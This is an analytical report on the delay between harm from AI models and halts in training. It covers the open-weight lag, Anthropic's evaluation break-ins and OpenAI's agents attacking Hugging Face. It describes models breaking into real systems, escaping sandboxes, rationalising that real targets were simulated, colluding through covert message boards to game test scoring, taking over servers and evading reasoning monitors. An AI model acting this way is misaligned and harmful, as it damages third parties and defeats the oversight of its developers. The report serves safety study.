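Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic ran the models in these cases on computers they controlled, so they could limit conversations, ban users or withdraw a model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up those options at release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that people can remove the safeguards and pass copies on. A halt on new training does not stop people from using the copies they already have.

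Open-weight models also trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The frontier is therefore already months ahead when a harmful open-weight model finishes training. The total delay doesn't include this lead, because the first of its five stages starts when that training ends.

Estimates differ on how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined measure of ability, and looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

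Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. It had earlier put the average at three months.

These estimates are closer than they look, because they measure slightly different things. Epoch AI's is an average over a period, while Raschka's is for a single day soon after a strong release. The choice of day affects the result a good deal. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days. Raschka's figures at release also vary widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, and Ergo was 175.

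The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. If so, combined scores that rely on public tests make open-weight models look more capable than they are.

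For a halt triggered by harm, general ability matters less than the ability to do damage, and hacking is the best-studied example. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Zhipu AI in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against whole computer networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so on this evidence the gap has narrowed. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, bases its estimate on a later Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, and an index of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that estimate in October as the gap between the best open-weight model at the time and the best closed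 ones.

The estimates differ on the trend. AISI's gap shrank, Epoch AI's average grew slightly, and Raschka's figures show no clear direction. All of them measure from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the time when companies use their models privately, as Raschka acknowledges. The gap between an open-weight model and the best model inside a company is larger than any of these estimates.

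Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. By mid-September, about five months later, people could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers consider strong at the same kind of work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing product and has reason to stress the dangers of free ones, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

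In the five months in between, organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. The gap might also help a halt, because harm from a closed model could serve as a warning several months before everyone has the same abilities. But this works only if the halt also covers the companies that publish weights, since they would otherwise catch up while the leaders wait.

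Suppose that criminals downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, took four months to learn to use it for an attack, and only investigators knew about the attack for another two months. The public would learn of it in early May 2027. By then, the public would have had access to closed models of similar ability for eight months, and the companies that made them would have had them for longer. A halt could stop the companies from developing their next models, but the criminals could keep using their copy of Kimi.

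Price may make such cases more common. At the developers' list prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, it cost just over a dollar.

### The cases stage by stage

No company announced a halt in training over the cases below, so the last stage of the delay never began. The table ends when each harm became public, the earliest that outsiders could have demanded a halt.

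| Stage | GPT-4 in Bing | GPT-4o (Raine lawsuit) | Claude Code espionage | Misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | February 7, 2023 | May 13, 2024 | Between February 24 and August 5, 2025 | Various Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models |
| Release to harm | 7 days or less | 11 months (alleged) | Less than 7 months | Unknown |
| Harm to discovery | Immediate | Soon after the death, by the parents | Unknown | Unknown |
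| Discovery to public knowledge | 2 days | About 4 months | 2 months | Up to 9 months |
| Release to public knowledge | 9 days | 15 months | 3 to 9 months | Unknown |
| Attribution | Model confirmed 26 days after the article | Cause disputed in court | Tool named, exact model uncertain | Model families named |
| Newer models released by then | None | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Fable 5.1 |

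## Why did Anthropic find break-ins by its own models only months later?

The cases described so far involved models that the public was already using. Between January and July 2026, four of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the kind the company runs before release. Each model was taking part in a hacking exercise against a made-up target. Anthropic did not learn of the break-ins until late July.

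An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the first break-in, in January. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5 carried out the later ones, the earliest of which date from April. Anthropic disclosed the later three on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the January one on September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The public learned of the April break-ins after three to four months, and of the January one after more than seven.

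### Why nobody noticed

The exercises ran in a test environment built by Irregular, an outside company that creates such tests for Anthropic and helps run them. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that Irregular also built the environment for the January test. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup. Neither company realised this until July.

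Nobody was watching the exercises as they ran. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and it already monitored the coding agents its staff used. But it admitted on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

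Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work, since each run involved 10 to 34 hours of activity. There were also warning signs. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real website with real users. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to give up eight times, according to Anthropic, but a fault in the test software kept the session going. None of these attempts led anyone to look at the run.

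Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations from the later cases, and the two it reached had not detected anything either. In the Mythos 5 case, a public website's automatic security checks took less than an hour to remove something harmful that the model had uploaded. But the website's operators had no way to tell that it came from an AI company's test, and Anthropic informed them only after its own review.

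More monitoring might not have caught the worst case. Anthropic later ran the transcripts through the system it uses to review its own agents' completed work. The system flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written claims that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about half. A new live monitor reliably catches all these break-ins, but Anthropic built it after learning what they looked like.

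### Two searches

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review its own transcripts. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified three incidents by July 24. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27.

These dates show that almost all of the delay came before anyone looked for break-ins. Once Anthropic searched, it found them in a day, and it needed no extra time to attribute them because the transcripts showed which model had done what. The first halt, on cyber evaluations, took effect within hours. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the break-ins might have gone unnoticed much longer.

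The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set, which included the January break-in, in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. Both discoveries began with something outside Anthropic's routine checks.

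It isn't clear exactly when Anthropic identified the fourth incident. Its August 31 post mentioned only three, so Anthropic either had not yet found the fourth or was not ready to disclose it.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included records from reinforcement learning and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has now found the worst cases, although the search again depended on an AI model to recognise them.

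### What a halt in September would have met

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the dates of the public releases below. The list also includes the models that Anthropic is known to have used or tested privately.

| Date in 2026 | Claude model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Opus 4.6 | In testing; first break-in |
| February 5 | Opus 4.6 | Public release |
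| February 17 | Sonnet 4.6 | Public release |
| February 24 | Mythos Preview | Internal use; selected partners from April 7 |
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 | Public release |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 | Public release |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 public, Mythos 5 for vetted partners; both suspended from June 12 to July 1 |
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 | Public release |
| By mid-July | "Model 2" | Internal use only |
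| By July 24 | Research model in the third disclosed incident | In testing, unreleased |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | Public release |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 public, Mythos 5.1 for vetted users |

The research model may be Model 2, although Anthropic described only Model 2 as noticeably better than Mythos 5.

If Anthropic had noticed the first break-in when it happened, a halt in January could have stopped Opus 4.6 before its release and Mythos Preview before staff began to use it. By September 9, Anthropic had given customers or partners eight models newer than Opus 4.6, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. The two Sonnets belong to a cheaper line, so not all eight are more capable than Opus 4.6, but Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 certainly are.

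The public learned of the January break-in eight days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so some of its training took place in June or later. A halt as late as the start of June, more than four months after the break-in, would still have interrupted that training.

Anthropic identified the three later cases only on July 24, the day it released Opus 5. Anthropic says that by August 31 it had resumed most of the reinforcement learning it paused after the incidents. A halt triggered by the January case would have had to stop that training again.

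Outsiders also knew less about the newest model than they could have. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A month earlier, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests.

### How the diagnosis changed

Anthropic knew within a day which models were responsible, but took six weeks to decide what had gone wrong. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is behavior by the model itself that its developers don't want. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

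By August 31 Anthropic considered the incidents both an operational failure and an alignment failure. On September 9 it faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Anthropic conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what Claude had written.

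Most of the new evidence concerned Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised this in only three cases, about 1%. It could tell that the systems were real, but it rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

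The researchers also replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to its plan, changing the evidence it saw. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. When told plainly that the system was live on the public internet, the model abandoned that route every time, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

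That last result is the best evidence for the milder view of Mythos 5, because it suggests that the model would not knowingly attack a real target. But outside a test, such a clear warning may not appear at the right moment. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well, because that model identified its target as a real company. When researchers asked it at various points whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. But when they asked who had given permission, it always answered that nobody had. In replays of the incident, it almost never mentioned permission unprompted.

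AISI's test also counts against the operational explanation. Anthropic notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a mistaken connection can't explain what the model did in the test. As of September, Anthropic had not yet analysed the transcripts from that test.

Anthropic had already reported in July that Mythos 5 recognised early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Later experiments, which took time, changed the interpretation of these events more than the known facts.

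The operational explanation was partly right. Anthropic still believes a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. It found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to hide what it had done, and it expects such behaviour to be rare in ordinary use.

But whether development halts could depend heavily on the diagnosis. If a rule required evidence that the model itself was at fault, Anthropic's own account would not have met it on July 30, and might have met it on August 31 or September 9. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in between. Before it had finished the analysis, Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, citing uncertainty after the incidents. METR's independent investigation was initially set to last eight weeks, so anyone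 who wanted an outside opinion had to wait even longer.

### What an old model's incident reveals about its successors

By the time an incident is discovered, the company may have replaced the model involved. It can then argue that the incident has little bearing on its current models. Anthropic had some reason to think so in July. Of the three models in the incidents it then knew about, only the newest, the unreleased research model, stopped after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that the three incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison.

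The warning was justified. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later, with about a 43% chance of doing so within a hundred actions if each set of ten carried an independent 5.5% chance. But if a model that carries on once is likely to keep carrying on, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

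Anthropic then compared eight models in new simulated tests. One was a hacking exercise that the model could not solve without going beyond its permitted targets. Another was a set of ordinary software and data tasks that it could not complete without testing or breaking the limits of a sandbox.

| Claude model | Released in 2026 | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to get out of the sandbox |
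|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 17 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | June 30 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 33% | 0% |

Every model shows a tendency to take harmful actions in the hacking exercise, so an incident with an old model suggests that its successors may have the same fault, but it doesn't reliably show how severe the fault will be. Someone who used Opus 4.6 to estimate the severity after the January break-in would have been roughly right for Opus 4.7, but would have underestimated it for Mythos 5 by a factor of four.

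These percentages probably exaggerate how often the models would misbehave in real use, because the AI system running the tests tries to provoke misbehavior. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, they always wrote, correctly, that they thought the environment was fake. Comparing models is more informative than looking at any single percentage, but the comparison also depends on the test. In one replay of the research model's incident, starting where the research model had begun attacking unrelated systems, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the much older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

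A decision during training may explain part of the jump with Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one of which included early forms of training tasks that taught it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for admitting that a task was impossible. Staff found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic's tests at the time showed only a small decline in alignment, within the range it had seen before, but it now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of the tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single cause for the fault, but this result suggests that its severity depends partly on choices a company makes for each new model.

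Pre-release tests did not show the difference. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and rated the alignment risk very low. If regulators had ordered a halt after the January incident and lifted it once a successor passed the usual tests, Mythos 5 would probably have passed.

Mythos 5.1 had itself got past a sandbox before anyone outside Anthropic knew about the January case. On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that the model had exploited a flaw during outside testing to read files beyond its environment, and rated the incident as low severity. Anthropic found the model better behaved overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models the company had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that the model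 may be harder to monitor.

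## What did OpenAI halt after the Hugging Face incident, and what was already in training?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, whereas Anthropic's break-ins stayed hidden for months, partly because the victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. Within two weeks, OpenAI had stopped training and using the model that did most of the damage. It also paused part of the training of Astra, its next flagship model. Of the cases in which an incident slowed a successor model, this one has the clearest dates.

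Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. For that investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, mostly from July 7 to 13. They did not examine the earlier signs in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's plans to prevent another incident, so OpenAI is the main source for those.

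### Nine weeks of early signs

On May 8, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an effectively impossible task: a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, with no internet access. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around the block and failed. Four days later, another agent with a similar problem left a note on an internal server that many agents shared, asking the others for a file. More agents found these notes and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board.

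By May 26 some agents had got onto the internet, partly with information from the board. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access around then, but OpenAI doesn't mention any action that followed. Also on May 26, agents doing unrelated research work used other people's accounts to create content on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack. But it was an unauthorised action on another company's system, so a rule with a low enough threshold could have triggered a halt more than six weeks before the attack.

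The signs became harder to miss on June 26, when agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym took control of the shared server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable late on July 4. On July 5 responders took the server offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI then rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it had found and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

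OpenAI had treated the problem as a server fault. It repaired the server and went back to testing the same models, which still tended to look for a way out. The June responders had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these early signals could have led to a quicker response.

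Training was also making the behaviour worse. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the model probed systems outside its task more as the run went on. Agents' unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as passing each other data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which reinforced it.

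OODA Loop's *What Happened*, a critical account of the incident, stresses that models built the message board during ordinary training, not during a hacking test that might have excused it, and that OpenAI then trained on the results. OpenAI's account largely supports this. It says the agents that rebuilt the board in July came from training that took place while the first board existed. A halt in late May would therefore probably have interrupted the training of the model that later did most of the harm.

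OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, although OpenAI, like Anthropic, designed its new monitoring with hindsight. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack and let the run continue, which is why the company has since changed its rules on alerts as well as its software.

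### From harm to halt in two weeks

The attack grew out of tests that OpenAI launched after the server came back. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used a new message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

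The two investigations disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents trying to steal solutions to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. Neither found that the agents were after anything from Hugging Face beyond help with cheating, but METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

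The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator access on several groups of servers. By July 13 they had also taken passwords and other credentials, some private data and four private collections of source code. No one at OpenAI knew this was happening. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once. The worst of the harm was over before anyone at OpenAI could have ordered a halt.

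Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI made the connection because of a different attack. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, where agents were again taking control of servers. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

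On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they matched it in less than a day. Hugging Face might well have traced the attack to OpenAI without the second incident, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

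OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The table counts the days before and after the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from first harm |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Agent in training tries to get around the internet block | 64 before |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices | 46 before |
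| June 27 | Alert; staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over a server | 6 before |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume | 4 before |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 after |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own tests | 9 after |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |
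| July 23 | Staff report the main model's family shut down | 12 after |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | 14 after |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint | 18 after |

July 11 is a fairly generous starting point, because agents had broken into an application that another organisation's customer ran on the cloud service Modal two days earlier, and there had been unauthorised activity on May 26, 60 days before the halt on July 25. Even 60 days is short compared with the fifteen months between GPT-4o's release and the Raine lawsuit, or with the time Anthropic took to find its January break-in.

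The main model was unreleased, so the first two stages of the delay did not occur. OpenAI was still training the model or versions of it on July 25, so the halt came before that training ended, which is the best result a harm-based halt can have.

Surprisingly, the shutdown was the slowest part of OpenAI's response. The company controlled every copy of the main model and had every reason to act quickly, but after linking the attack to its tests, it took five days to stop all training and use of that model. It took four more days to find the last checkpoint, a version that hardly anyone was using. OpenAI is now building tools that can stop a given kind of test or agent across the whole company, which suggests that it had no quick way to do so in July.

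### Which models took part

OpenAI's July 21 announcement named one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and described the other only as "even more capable" (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). According to the technical report, the unnamed model carried out most of the attack. It was a research prototype about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

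GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, had a smaller part in the attack. Some of its agents posted on the message board, and a few got into Hugging Face's systems, where one copied some rows from a private dataset. The halt covered the prototype in all its forms, but OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale. It argues that the agents in the test ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Its later experiments also found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products.

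OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and no published evidence contradicts this. But on July 19, agents running on another internal model found material left behind by the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator control of OpenAI's server. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". OpenAI did not intend to release this model either.

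That distinction matters for whether Astra would behave the same way, but much less for timing. OpenAI could not have post-trained and tested a member of the Astra family unless its pretraining was already finished or nearly finished. So by July 19, eight days after the first harm at Hugging Face and two days before the public heard of OpenAI's part in it, a model from the successor's family was running inside the company.

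Astra's size also suggests that its training started early. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, said the company had pretrained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for training, at a data centre in Texas. It was OpenAI's largest training project, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Because pretraining takes a long time, most of Astra's probably took place before the attack.

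### What OpenAI paused, and for which reason

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that summer: the Hugging Face incident and the discovery, on the night of August 6, that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It often gives these reasons together.

The Hugging Face incident led to OpenAI's first pauses. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped using frontier models on its research computers for any work in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, makes clear that this pause included some of Astra's training and was meant to secure the systems on which training runs.

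OpenAI has not given the dates of the two-week pause. If it began in the week after July 20, it ended in the first ten days of August, at about the time of the finding on Astra. The slowdown was already under way before that finding became public. Earlier that week, at the Black Hat security conference, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

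OpenAI based its finding on tests of Astra's abilities, not on evidence of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, sets a capability threshold for cybersecurity called "Critical". A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". After several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

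From then on, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, whereas the rules it introduced after the incident had covered only reinforcement learning and tests. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise attributes the strict controls on training and testing to the incident, and the extra protection for Astra and similar models to the finding. That protection includes encrypted checkpoints and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely.

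| What OpenAI paused | Main reason | When the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| Training and use of the research prototype and its derivatives | Incident | No general restart announced |
| Use of frontier models on research computers with code or internet tools | Incident | In stages, beginning soon afterwards |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some for Astra | Incident | After two weeks |
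| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and Astra's abilities | August 28 |
| Astra work below the stricter security standard | August 7 finding | In stages; much still paused on August 18 |
| Some smaller experimental runs | New safety requirements | Still paused on September 1 |

The halt to the largest run is the hardest to attribute to one cause. In its August 18 post, OpenAI attributed its wider slowdown to the incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. In its September post, it said it had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher standards for the systems those runs would use. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, more than five weeks after it had linked the attack to its own models.

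Before August 7, OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training because of the Hugging Face incident, but news coverage mostly attributed the slowdown to the model's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns, which is a fair description of what happened on August 7.

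The two reasons may also be less separate than OpenAI's posts suggest. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that in late July, more than a week before the finding, safety experts were arguing that the attack showed OpenAI's models to be at the "Critical" level. OpenAI did not act on that reading. It waited for tests of Astra and then, with no attacker to identify or victim to contact, announced new restrictions about a day after it had the results. The threshold was still triggered late in one respect, because a member of Astra's family had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers eighteen days earlier.

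On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. Among other things, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying customers. The release came 54 days after the first harm at Hugging Face and 27 days after the August 7 announcement. OpenAI had not set a release date before the pauses, so outsiders can't tell how long the pauses delayed Astra.

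### Early enough to help, or one model too late?

The case supports two opposite conclusions. One is that the harm came early enough for OpenAI to respond while it could still change the successor. The harm came from a prototype with no customers, and the damage was limited. OpenAI tightened security, monitored more of Astra's training and delayed the largest run. People who favour harm-based halts hope a mild incident will prompt this kind of response.

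Astra's behaviour gives this view some support. After the incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, according to the September 1 post. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48% on what appears to be the same kind of test. Astra never tried it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

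It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the pause. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which changed the pretraining data, and those changes must have been made before the pause. On September 9 OpenAI also added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested.

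The other conclusion is that the successor was already too far along for a halt to stop it. When the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, Astra's family had probably finished most of its pretraining, and it was running in tests by July 19. Despite what OpenAI halted in July, within four weeks of the attack it had a model that it feared might pass the highest level for hacking in its own framework. A halt meant to keep a model as capable as Astra from existing would have had to begin well before the harm.

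OpenAI's existing models may have helped shorten the time available. Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI has not publicly said how much time this saved.

The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because they are about different successors. The incident came too late to prevent Astra but early enough to delay the larger training runs for later versions of it. In that sense the halt was about one model late, even though it came only two weeks after the harm. A quicker response in July would have done little to prevent Astra. Responding to the signs in May might have done more, because less of Astra's training was complete then, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much was left.

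The halt was also partial and voluntary. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on the market, continued some work on Astra and decided itself when its new safeguards were good enough to restart the largest run. It restarted that run two days after METR published its investigation, which had not assessed those safeguards. OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

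Astra may also make the next incident harder to notice. OpenAI's monitors depend largely on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Yicai reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers this kind of monitoring fragile and expects it to work less well as models improve. OpenAI linked the July attack to its own tests within nine days, but only because the victim had noticed the intrusion and helped, and because the agents had left their files where investigators could find them.

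## How far does the frontier move before a halt takes effect?

OpenAI's halt in July came two weeks after the first harm at Hugging Face, but the frontier had already advanced by about one model. Adam Raine's parents sued fifteen months after the release of GPT-4o, when GPT-5 was already on sale. One way to compare such different delays is to count the successors that exist when the halt takes effect and estimate how much more capable the newest one is than the model that did the harm. The formulas below are an original calculation based on published growth rates.

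### The condition for success

The calculation uses four quantities:

- A is the total delay.
- g is the interval between one new frontier model and the next.
- r is the growth in the frontier's capability per unit of time.
- M is the margin, the distance in capability between the harmful model and the critical model.

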